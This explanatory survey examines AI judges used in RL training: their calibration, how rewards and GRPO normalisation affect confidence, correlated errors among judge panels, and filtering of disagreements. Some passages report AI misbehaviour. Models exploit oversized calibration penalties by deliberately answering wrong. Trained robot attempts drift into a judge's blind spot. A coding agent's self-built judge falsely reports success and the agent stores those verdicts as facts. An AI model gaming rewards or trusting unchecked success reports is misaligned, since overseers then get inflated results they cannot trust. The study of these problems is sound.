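The judge had not changed, but more of the remaining cubes hung below the rim of the tray, where the camera could not easily show the gap beneath them. In a separate test, the judge accepted 148 of 160 cubes below the rim and none of 160 above it. Some of the shift came from how the researchers updated the robot's controller, since updating it on all attempts, good and bad, raised the judge's miss rate by 10 points. The final rate is also based on only 175 hanging cubes. Still, the experiment shows that a judge can miss fewer failures in total while missing a larger share of those that remain.

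A test that measures a judge's blind spots before training can therefore be out of date by the time training ends. Li and colleagues' survey describes a coding agent that had to build its own judge for simulated robot tasks. The agent calibrated the judge on 16 attempts, then used it to decide when later attempts had succeeded. The judge reported success 699 times and was wrong 91% of the time, and the agent stored the judge's verdicts in memory as facts. Developers can guard against this by regularly collecting new attempts from the model in training, including ones the judge accepted, and checking them without using the judge. They also need to sort the errors by kind, because an overall error rate could hide a blind spot like the one for former capitals.

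## Whether training makes judges overconfident

Developers can catch some of a judge's mistakes by checking only its low-confidence verdicts. This works only if the judge's confidence is lower when it is more likely to be wrong. A judge is calibrated if about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at other confidence levels. It is overconfident if fewer are right than its confidence implies.

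### Measuring a judge's confidence

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts verdicts into bins by confidence, usually ten, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ/*N*) · |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|,

where bin *b* contains *n*ᵦ of the *N* verdicts. Suppose a judge gives ten verdicts with 90% confidence, of which eight are right, and ten with 60% confidence, of which five are right. Both bins are off by 10 points, so the ECE is 0.10.

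The Brier score is the average of (*q* − *o*)², where *q* is the confidence in a verdict and *o* is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. This judge's Brier score is 0.215. Lower is better for both the Brier score and ECE, but a judge can have a perfect ECE even if its confidence is no higher for right verdicts than for wrong ones. This judge is right 13 times out of 20, so if it reported 65% confidence every time, its ECE would be zero, but its Brier score would worsen slightly to 0.228.

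A judge's confidence can be measured in three ways. Verdict probability is the probability the model gives to the token "A" or "B" as its verdict. Agreement is the share of repeated samples that reach the same verdict. Stated confidence is a number the judge writes, such as "80%". Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) measured all three for GPT-4o in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, using JudgeBench, a set of response pairs in which one is correct and the other is subtly wrong. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.45 for verdict probability, 0.47 for agreement and 0.39 for stated confidence. Verdict probability is least useful for judges that reason first, because their reasoning has usually determined the verdict before they write it.

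### Why a 0/1 reward discourages doubt

Suppose a judge sees many similar pairs, and response A is labelled better in 70% of them. If the judge always picks A, its average reward is 0.70. If it picks A in 70% of its rollouts, to reflect its uncertainty, its average reward is only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Training therefore pushes it toward picking A every time, and its samples then agree completely on verdicts that are right 70% of the time. A KL penalty reduces this effect only a little. If the base model picks A half the time and the penalty coefficient β is 0.1, the optimal judge picks A in 98% of rollouts.

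The same reward does not directly affect stated confidence. A judge receives 1 for a correct verdict whether it states 70% or 99% confidence, so any change in stated confidence is a side effect of training.

Training with a Brier penalty encourages a judge to state its confidence accurately. If A has a 70% chance of being correct and the judge picks it with confidence *q*, the expected penalty is 0.7(1 − *q*)² + 0.3*q*². This is 0.30 at *q* = 1, 0.25 at *q* = 0.9 and 0.21 at *q* = 0.7, which is the minimum. The Brier penalty is therefore a proper scoring rule, meaning that honest reporting gives the best expected score.

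### What happens to confidence during RL

Many judges are probably overconfident before their RL begins. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open models on multiple-choice questions before and after instruction tuning. Their average expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.06 to 0.22, mostly because of the tuning and partly because of the chat format. The tuned models were also more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer proposed by a user, by an average of 18 points when they stated their confidence as a percentage. If judges have the same bias, a simple way to reduce it would be to present a judge's verdict to it as a user's suggestion before asking for its confidence.

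Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, tracked an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model during GRPO training on maths problems, with a reward based only on whether its answers were correct. Its average confidence on AIME 2024 rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. A version of ECE that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy rose from 0.312 to 0.362. They use this version because ordinary ECE can fall just from a model getting more answers right.

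An experiment by Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, shows how misleading ordinary ECE can be. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. With a 0/1 reward, accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0% and the ECE of the model's stated confidence fell from 0.53 to 0.37. But the trained model's Brier score was also 0.37, which is what a model with 63% accuracy gets by claiming 100% confidence every time. Its AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.50, so its confidence no longer contained any useful information. (It had contained very little before, with an AUROC of 0.54.)

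Accuracy matters just as much when comparing judges. Tian and colleagues tested 14 models on JudgeBench and found accuracies from 20% to 77% and ECEs from 0.12 to 0.74. (Some accuracies may be below 50% because JudgeBench's official protocol presents each pair in both orders.) If a judge is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. That sum was between 82% and 95% for 13 of the 14 models, so the judges' confidence varied much less than their accuracy. The test shows that overconfidence is common among judges, but it doesn't show that RL causes it, because it didn't compare any model before and after RL.

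### J1 and its base models

Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, provide a direct test, because they measured the confidence of the RL-trained J1 judges and of the models those judges started from. They used JudgeBench, RewardBench and two parts of another benchmark, PPE, one with checkable answers and one with human preferences. The table gives the ECE before and after J1's training:

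| Benchmark | Source of confidence | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPE, checkable | Stated | 0.174 → 0.213 | 0.131 → 0.074 | 0.108 → 0.105 |
| PPE, preferences | Stated | 0.166 → 0.188 | 0.121 → 0.120 | 0.194 → 0.195 |
| JudgeBench | Stated | 0.188 → 0.263 | 0.145 → 0.155 | 0.107 → 0.113 |
| RewardBench | Stated | 0.038 → 0.007 | 0.045 → 0.078 | 0.027 → 0.043 |
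| PPE, checkable | Agreement | 0.170 → 0.260 | 0.208 → 0.144 | 0.145 → 0.130 |
| PPE, preferences | Agreement | 0.155 → 0.311 | 0.226 → 0.200 | 0.083 → 0.071 |
| JudgeBench | Agreement | 0.193 → 0.259 | 0.243 → 0.204 | 0.276 → 0.124 |
| RewardBench | Agreement | 0.071 → 0.078 | 0.052 → 0.033 | 0.035 → 0.251 |

The smallest judge became more overconfident. Its accuracy on JudgeBench was 54.9% both before and after training, so its higher expected calibration error must come from its confidence, which seems to have risen from about 74% to about 81%. Its calibration improved only on RewardBench, the easiest benchmark, where its accuracy rose from 74% to 84%.

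The larger judges show no such pattern. On PPE's checkable pairs, the 70-billion-parameter judge's accuracy rose by about 7 points and its average confidence by only about 2, so its calibration improved. The agreement among its samples became better calibrated on all four benchmarks, although the 0/1 reward should push samples toward unwarranted agreement. The Qwen judge's stated confidence hardly changed, but the agreement among its samples changed a lot in both directions.

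The J1 judges' stated confidence was no worse at separating right verdicts from wrong ones after training than before. On JudgeBench, the AUROC of stated confidence, which measures this separation independently of calibration, rose from 0.47 to 0.54 for the smallest judge and from 0.58 to 0.62 for the 70-billion-parameter judge, and stayed at 0.69 for the Qwen judge. With 620 pairs, the increases could be due to chance.

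Radharapu and colleagues conclude that the trained and untrained judges are similarly calibrated, which is roughly right for the stated confidence of the two larger judges. The comparison covers only one family of judges, and they were prompted to express any doubts in their reasoning, which probably helped their calibration. But the results give little support to the idea that rewarding verdicts inevitably makes judges much more overconfident.

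### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani and colleagues' remedy, called RLCR, adds a Brier penalty to the usual reward. The model gives an answer and a confidence *q*, and earns

*R* = *o* − (*q* − *o*)²,

where *o* is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer is right with probability *p*, the best report is *q* = *p*, and the expected reward is then *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². In the earlier example, picking A with 70% confidence earns 0.49 on average and picking B with 30% confidence earns 0.09. A judge trained this way would still pick A every time, so its samples would still agree too much. Only the stated number would show its doubt.

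| Model | Accuracy, training task | ECE, training task | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA: base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA: 0/1 reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Maths: base model | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Maths: 0/1 reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Maths: RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

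RLCR greatly improved calibration and lowered accuracy by less than a point on the training tasks. The prompt also asked the model to analyze its uncertainty, but most of the improvement came from the reward. Adding the same analysis to the model trained with the 0/1 reward lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Ma and colleagues found a larger loss of accuracy. On five maths benchmarks, RLCR averaged 4.3 points below their own method, DCPO, which matched ordinary GRPO. They attribute the loss to a conflict between accuracy and calibration. Models tend to be more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, so training an overconfident model to answer correctly more often also raises its confidence.

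In their proof, however, they hold accuracy fixed when they derive the effect on calibration. Suppose a judge is 95% confident in its right verdicts and 85% confident in its wrong ones. If its accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, its average confidence rises only from 91% to 92%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 31 points to 22. The accuracy loss in their experiments may therefore have another cause.

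DCPO rewards the reasoning and the confidence separately, and each reward affects only its own tokens. The confidence target depends partly on whether the answer was right and partly on the share of right answers in the group, so if six of eight rollouts are right, the share pulls the target toward 75%. On maths, DCPO reduced the Qwen3 model's expected calibration error from 0.435 to 0.128. If a judge's rollouts all picked the same response, the share would be either 0% or 100% on each pair and would add no information beyond the label.

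A calibration penalty that is too large can also encourage wrong answers. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, show that a model may then earn more by deliberately answering wrongly with zero confidence than by trying to answer correctly. If the Brier penalty were three times as large as RLCR's, a model that had a 50% chance of success and stated 50% confidence would earn 0.5 − 3 × 0.25 = −0.25 on average, while a deliberate failure would earn 0. They found that models exploit such rewards on real datasets, and proved that a Brier penalty no larger than RLCR's prevents this.

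Pairwise judges have less opportunity to exploit the penalty than judges that score responses from 0 to 10, which can often find a score that is certain to be wrong. In a pairwise comparison, if A is right with probability 0.7, B is wrong with probability 0.7, so both verdicts carry the same expected penalty and A still earns more for correctness. A pairwise judge could exploit the penalty only by giving an unusable verdict that counts as wrong.

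*Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO with a Brier reward to train judges to state the probability that response B is better. The labels came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played a variety of personas to imitate human disagreement. Compared with prompting the same model to reason and then state a probability, training raised a Qwen2.5 judge's agreement with the majority label from 72% to 86% and lowered its ECE from 0.169 to 0.102. A Gemma-2 judge's agreement rose from 79% to 87%, but its ECE did not improve (0.087 before, 0.088 after). These results show that a judge can become more accurate when rewarded for honest probabilities, but the experiment didn't include a judge trained on verdicts alone, so it can't show whether that training would have produced a more accurate judge.

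### When GRPO undoes a proper reward

The choice of algorithm can cancel the benefit of a proper scoring rule. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict whether switching off a gene would have a strong effect on a cell. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual result, which is also a proper scoring rule. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.292 with GRPO, 0.036 with GRPO without its division by the group's standard deviation, and 0.038 with PPO. Accuracy was 67% or 68% in all three cases.

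The Brier example shows why the division matters. Suppose A is right in 70% of such pairs, and four of a judge's eight rollouts pick A with 70% confidence while the other four pick it with 90%. When A is right, the penalties are 0.09 and 0.01, so the 90% rollouts do slightly better. When A is wrong, the penalties are 0.49 and 0.81, so they do much worse. On average, the 70% rollouts have the lower penalty.

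Dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between small and large gaps in reward. In every group, the better four rollouts get an advantage of +1 and the worse four get −1. The bolder rollouts are the better four 70% of the time, so their advantage averages 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, and training reinforces 90% confidence over the correct 70%. This may also be why Li and colleagues' judges still had ECEs of 0.09 to 0.10, if their version of GRPO kept the division.

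Whether RL makes a judge overconfident depends on the reward and on how the algorithm normalises it. Changing the reward while keeping the same algorithm can make stated confidence much better calibrated, and changing the normalisation can make calibration good or bad under the same reward. Developers can also influence whether a model errs towards overconfidence or underconfidence. Tan and colleagues designed rewards that penalised one more heavily than the other, and the trained models tended to err in the direction penalised less. Excessive agreement among samples is harder to avoid, because any reward for correct verdicts favours always giving the verdict more likely to be correct.

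### Correcting confidence after training

Another option is to leave the judge unchanged and estimate its confidence separately. Radharapu and colleagues used 4,000 labelled verdicts from PPE to train linear probes that predict from the judges' activations whether each verdict is right. This doesn't reduce accuracy because the verdicts don't change, but it requires access to the activations and probably a new probe whenever the judge is retrained. On PPE's checkable pairs, the probes' ECE was 0.02 to 0.07 for the three J1 judges, compared with 0.07 to 0.21 for stated confidence.

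The probes were only slightly better than stated confidence at identifying doubtful verdicts. On JudgeBench, their AUROC for the J1 judges was between 0.55 and 0.69, an improvement of less than two points. Most of the improvement in ECE therefore came from lowering the judges' confidence overall. This gives developers a more realistic error rate but little help in choosing which verdicts to check.

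Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, wanted a judge whose probabilities could serve directly as rewards for training another model. They used a 26-billion-parameter model that they had adapted to choose among options without writing any text. It answers whether a solution's final answer is correct, once with "correct" listed first and once with "incorrect" first, and they average the two probabilities to reduce order bias. A formula with two adjustable numbers then corrects the average *p*:

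*r* = σ(*a* · log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) + *b*),

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). They fitted *a* ≈ 1.04 and *b* ≈ −0.56 on 1,024 labelled maths solutions, so a raw probability of 80% becomes a reward of about 0.71. The correction doesn't change which of two responses scores higher, so it can't damage the judge's ranking, but it can't add a missing criterion either.

They used this reward to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model on maths, without showing the judge any reference answers. On the solutions the model produced during training, the judge's ECE was 0.074. A judge that used ordinary token probabilities from the same underlying 27-billion-parameter model, with the same kind of correction, had an ECE of 0.141. The trained model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% using a reward from the answer key and 72.8% using a random reward.

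The model trained with the worse-calibrated judge scored 75.5%, and the difference of 1.3 points is within the margin of error. Better calibration may matter little here because GRPO learns from differences between responses to the same problem, and in 57% of groups the responses were either all correct or all incorrect. The comparison also used only one training run per reward.

### Confidence on unfamiliar failures

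These corrections all work less well outside the data they were trained on. RLCR's ECE rose from 0.03 on HotpotQA to 0.21 on other tasks, although that was still half the base model's. Damani and colleagues also fitted a probe to the model trained with the 0/1 reward, and the probe's ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.38.

Radharapu and colleagues' probes transferred well to JudgeBench but left judges underconfident on RewardBench. The smallest J1 judge was right 84% of the time on RewardBench, but its probe's average confidence was only about 65%. The probe was trained on harder pairs, on which the judge was right about 60% of the time, and its confidence on RewardBench seems to reflect that lower success rate. Li and colleagues tested their judges on two unfamiliar benchmarks but reported only accuracy, so it is unclear whether the judges remained calibrated.

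In Agnihotri and Kapoor's experiments, by contrast, the judge was overconfident. When they trained only on problems the small model usually failed, the judge gave that model's solutions an average probability of 0.28 of being right, but only 17% were. On coding tasks, solutions that the uncorrected judge rated above 0.9 were right only 74% of the time. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest that a judge that reads code without running it can't see the unusual input that would make the code fail. Refitting the correction on 100 labelled coding answers reduced the expected calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090.

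All of these tests used new tasks or harder problems. None measured confidence on a kind of failure deliberately left out of a judge's training, where overall calibration could be especially misleading. Suppose a hospital's judge compares 1,000 pairs of discharge letters and reports 80% confidence every time. It is right on 779 of 950 ordinary pairs (82%) but only 21 of the 50 pairs (42%) where the nurse rule determines which letter is better. Its overall accuracy is exactly 80%, so its ECE is zero even though it is overconfident on the nurse pairs.

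The judge hasn't learned that a missing name matters, so the omission would not lower its confidence on those pairs. Staff who checked only its least confident verdicts would be no more likely to find these mistakes than staff who checked verdicts at random.

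## Whether training narrows the range of judgments

A second judge can catch a mistake that the first makes confidently, but only if it doesn't make the same mistake. Sampling the first judge again helps only if its verdict sometimes changes. Neither method helps with a fault that none of the judges' criteria cover. So a loss of diversity could mean that one judge's repeated verdicts vary less, that it uses fewer criteria across tasks, or that different judges have become more alike. Training can affect one of these without the others.

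Researchers often measure variation in verdicts by their entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each verdict. Entropy is zero if the verdict never changes and 1 bit if A and B are equally likely. Suppose two judges see the same 100 pairs ten times. One always picks A on the same 50 pairs and B on the other 50, while the other flips a coin every time. Both pick A about half the time overall, so their entropy across pairs is about 1 bit. Across repeats of any single pair, the first judge's entropy is zero and the second's is close to 1 bit.

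### Noise and minority views

RL with a 0/1 reward tends to lower the entropy of a judge's verdicts on any single pair of responses, because the judge maximizes its expected reward by always picking the response that most labels favour. This is an improvement if the judge had picked the other response only because it sometimes miscounted words.

But some minority verdicts are legitimate. Suppose a user asks for a condolence message, and 70% of people prefer a plain one while 30% prefer one that includes a prayer. A judge that picks the plain message in 70% of its rollouts matches this split. Training still moves it toward picking the plain message every time, though more slowly than if all the labels agreed. Because each pair usually has only one label, the reward is the same for a minority preference as for a careless error.

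A judge that must choose one message could reasonably choose the more popular one, but losing the split in people's preferences matters more when the judge's verdicts train another model. Suppose a chatbot starts out writing plain messages and messages with a prayer equally often, and is trained with a KL penalty whose coefficient β is 0.5. If the judge's verdicts give plain messages an average reward of 0.7 and messages with a prayer 0.3, plain messages make up 69% of the chatbot's messages at the optimum. If the judge always chooses the plain message, so that the rewards are 1 and 0, the share is 88%.

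### Predicting how people disagree

A judge that always gives the same verdict on an item might still be able to predict how people would split on it. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability on three tasks: detecting hate speech, recognising emotions in online posts and choosing between chatbot answers. Several people had labelled each item, and the models had to predict what share of them gave a particular label.

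Ni and colleagues used two main measures. The first is the correlation between the variance of the human labels, *p*(1 − *p*), and the variance the model predicts, which shows whether the model predicts more disagreement on items where people disagree more. The second is the average distance between the predicted share and the real one. If the real shares on two items are 40% and 50% and the model predicts 10% and 20%, it correctly predicts more disagreement on the second item, but both predicted shares are 30 points too low.

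The 60 setups combined five model sizes, three styles of reasoning, prompts with and without examples, and two ways of getting a prediction, either asking the model to state the share directly or sampling ten verdicts from it. Stating the share gave a better variance correlation in 95% of matched comparisons, so repeated sampling is a poor way to predict how people would disagree.

The next table covers contested items, on which at least a third of people chose the less common label. It gives each model's average distance from the human shares, so lower is better. The prompted models gave the share without examples, and the last column shows ModernBERT, a small model fine-tuned on human shares.

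| Dataset | No reasoning | Ordinary chain of thought | RL-style reasoning | Fine-tuned on human shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot answers | 0.272 | 0.202 | 0.240 | 0.094 |
| Hate speech | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.222 | 0.246 |
| Positive emotion | 0.294 | 0.237 | 0.260 | 0.148 |
| Negative emotion | 0.279 | 0.217 | 0.261 | 0.153 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.223 | 0.193 | 0.246 | 0.138 |

Ordinary chain of thought, where the prompt asks an instruction-tuned model to reason before answering, did better than RL-style reasoning on all five datasets. In 50 matched comparisons on contested items, the RL-style models won only 18%. Making them reason for longer rarely helped. But they beat models that didn't reason on four of the five datasets in the table. On randomly chosen items, the results were mixed.

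None of the prompted models did well on contested items. The real shares for these items all lie between one third and two thirds, so a model that always answered "50%" would be off by at most 0.167, less than every average error in the three prompted columns. That comparison also makes ModernBERT's result on chatbot answers less impressive. On randomly chosen pairs of answers, its variance correlation was only 0.003, so it may have learned little more than to predict fairly even splits. Human shares were more clearly useful for hate speech, where another small fine-tuned model reached a correlation of 0.554, compared with 0.461 for the best prompted model.

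In 40 examples where DeepSeek-R1 and its instruction-tuned counterpart disagreed, Ni and colleagues found that R1's responses usually assumed everyone would apply the labelling guidelines in the same way, while its counterpart's took more account of people's different backgrounds. Training on maths and code, where each question has one right answer, could plausibly cause this. However, four of the five RL-style models were trained to imitate R1's outputs, and none was trained as a judge, so the experiment gives only indirect evidence about how RL affects judges.

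More recent evidence on whether language models reproduce human disagreement is also mixed. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Kulmizev and colleagues, which found that models partly match human disagreement, with differences between models. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) trains models to reproduce individual annotators' labels and explanations. The annotators in its data differed in how often they used each label, so ambiguous items weren't the only source of their disagreement. The judges in *Judging with Confidence* also learned from a range of opinions, but those opinions were simulated.

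### Repeated and reworded questions

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested 25 judges on 880 items from four tasks: checking facts, rating the coherence of summaries, choosing the more relevant passage, and choosing the better response. No judge came close to giving the same answer to every item in a task. The lowest entropy of a judge's answers on any task was 0.881 bits, for a judge choosing between two responses. On coherence, every judge used at least four of the five possible ratings.

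This entropy is measured across items, so it would be just as high for a judge that never changed its verdict on any single item. The lowest value, 0.881 bits, may reflect position bias rather than a real preference between responses. It corresponds to a 70/30 split, but the benchmark shows each pair in both orders, so a judge without position bias would pick each position half the time.

Bellibatlu and colleagues also gave each judge the same prompt twice. Agreement between the two verdicts ranged from 63% to 100%, depending on the judge and the task. But 24 of the 25 judges ran at temperature zero, where a model always chooses its most probable token, so high agreement doesn't show that a judge gives the other verdict a low probability.

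Rewording the instruction revealed some of this hidden variation. Llama 3.1 8B always repeated its coherence rating when the prompt stayed the same, but kept it only 67% of the time when the wording changed. Among judges with sufficiently stable repeats, rewording lowered agreement by an average of 18 percentage points on coherence and 3 to 6 points on the other tasks. Much of the difference arises because coherence has five possible ratings. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the ratings into high and low, the drop shrank to 7 points. This variation is mostly noise, since the rewording gave the judges no reason to change their ratings.

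*JudgeSense* doesn't compare judges before and after RL. The J1 results come closer to such a comparison, but agreement among samples became better calibrated for some judges and worse calibrated for others.

None of these measures shows how many criteria a judge uses. A judge could give perfectly repeatable verdicts while applying different criteria to different tasks, such as checking recipes for allergens and contracts for missing dates. There is little evidence on whether training reduces this variety. In the ReVeR experiment, RL replaced many specific requirements with criteria about general quality, which suggests some narrowing. The count of distinct criteria after self-distillation doesn't show whether the range changed, because there was no base model count to compare it with.

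### What extra judges add

If three judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4%. If they always make the same errors, the vote is right only 70% of the time. If they give identical verdicts on 39% of pairs and independent ones on the rest, the correlation between their errors is 0.39 and the majority is right 75.1% of the time.

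Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. A standard formula converts the correlation into an effective number of independent votes:

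*n*(effective) = *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)φ),

where *k* is the number of judges and φ is their average error correlation. Nine judges are worth about 2.2 independent votes, and three would be worth about 1.7. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, while Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

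On RewardBench, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.0 independent votes, and the panel's accuracy was 92.7%, below its best member's 95.5%. Identifying the best member requires labels, so a panel can still protect developers from choosing a poor judge. In the sentence task, asking the judges to reason before answering raised their error correlation to 0.456.

Some of these shared errors may be defensible minority readings, because people often disagreed about the sentences. But on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 votes. Using labels sampled from the annotator pool, Kohli estimates that panels of people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes.

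Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same problem on a much larger scale in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even after accounting for whether they shared a developer.

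Errors of this kind distort a judge's assessment of other models. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it had also given. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had answered incorrectly.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity as the agreement between two models beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance:

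similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

For example, two models that are each right on 70% of four-option questions would agree 52% of the time by chance (0.7² + 0.3²/3). If they actually agree on 76%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure uses the probabilities the models give to each option, so it also reflects their confidence.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models and found that each judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after controlling for accuracy. Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51% right against 41%. They also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

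The problem persists in more recent tests. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. *CARE*, a method for combining judges' scores, is designed to correct for shared biases, such as a preference for long answers, because voting can amplify them.

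Judges still differ from one another. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of language models gave conflicting safety labels to 10–20% of examples, even when the models came from the same family. But judges can disagree often and still miss the same faults. Suppose three judges are each right on 42% of the hospital's nurse pairs, as in the earlier example. Even if their errors are independent, a majority vote lowers accuracy to 38%, because each judge is wrong more often than right.

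None of these panel studies isolates the effect of RL. Training several judges on the same preference labels could make their errors more alike, because they would all learn the same annotators' habits. Researchers could check this by training judges from different base models on the same labels and measuring how strongly their errors correlate before and after training.

### Disagreement in rubric rewards

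Disagreement between judges can also be useful during training. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, with a judge scoring each response against a rubric. They kept the rubrics fixed and changed the judge. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, the untrained model scored 0.257, and the trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339, depending on which of five judges had scored their responses during training.

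Liu and colleagues then tried pairs of judges. Their most effective step was to ignore responses on which the two judges' ratings differed by more than 1.2 points on a five-point scale. They did this by replacing the response's reward with the average reward of the others in its group, which made its advantage zero.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 |
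| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, averaged | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, averaged, ignoring disagreements | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, weighted by confidence, ignoring disagreements | 0.364 |

Ignoring responses the two judges disagreed on worked better than using the better judge alone, while averaging the judges did not, but the improvement may be partly luck. In a test on 1,000 HealthBench questions, the Gemini and DeepSeek pair scored 0.314 with no responses ignored, 0.273 with a threshold that ignored 2% of them, and 0.330 with one that ignored 5%. There is no obvious reason for ignoring 2% to lower the score that much, so much of the difference is probably variation between training runs. The researchers also chose the threshold using questions from the same benchmark. On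 a science test, where they trained five models per setting, the best pair scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

Discarding cases where judges disagree can also remove a correct judgment that only one judge made. Suppose one judge rates a recipe 2 because it contains an ingredient the user is allergic to, and the other misses the problem and rates it 5. If training averages the scores, the recipe gets 3.5 and still ranks below a safe recipe that both judges rate 5. If training discards the unsafe recipe, the model learns nothing from the first judge's warning. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method could discard cases where only one judge notices a safety problem.

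### Training one judge to imitate a panel

In *JudgePanel*, researchers at Amazon trained one 14-billion-parameter judge to simulate a panel's discussion. They first had several larger models assess pairs of chatbot responses separately, discuss any disagreements and pass unresolved cases to a final judge. The small model learned to write out the entire discussion, including the parts of three speakers, and was then trained further with RL.

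In one example, five shirts take four hours to dry in the sun, and a user asks how long 20 shirts would take. Both responses say 16 hours. One speaker prefers the response with the clearer explanation. Another points out that both answers are wrong because the shirts dry at the same time, and the final judge calls a tie.

Training on the discussions seems to help. Before RL, a model trained on them scored 83.8% on RM-Bench, compared with 78.6% for one trained on separate assessments and a majority vote. RL raised the score to 87.5%. On RewardBench, the finished judge scored 91.3%, while the real panel, with 260 billion parameters in total, scored 94.5%.

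Higher accuracy doesn't show that the judge preserves a range of views, and parts of the training work against this. The researchers kept only discussions whose final verdict matched the human label, about 8,500 of 20,000. One reward also discourages lasting disagreement. When a discussion ends in the right verdict, this reward is 1 if at least one speaker changed their verdict and 0.3 if nobody did. Suppose two speakers prefer the plain condolence message and one prefers the message with a prayer. If the label favours the plain one, the judge gets a higher reward when the third speaker switches than when all three keep their views.

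The researchers measured how varied the speakers' reasoning was, but didn't test whether the speakers' disagreements matched those between people or whether their errors were independent. One model writes all three parts, so the speakers have the same knowledge gaps. If that model has never learned that discharge letters must name a contact nurse, none of the speakers is likely to mention it.
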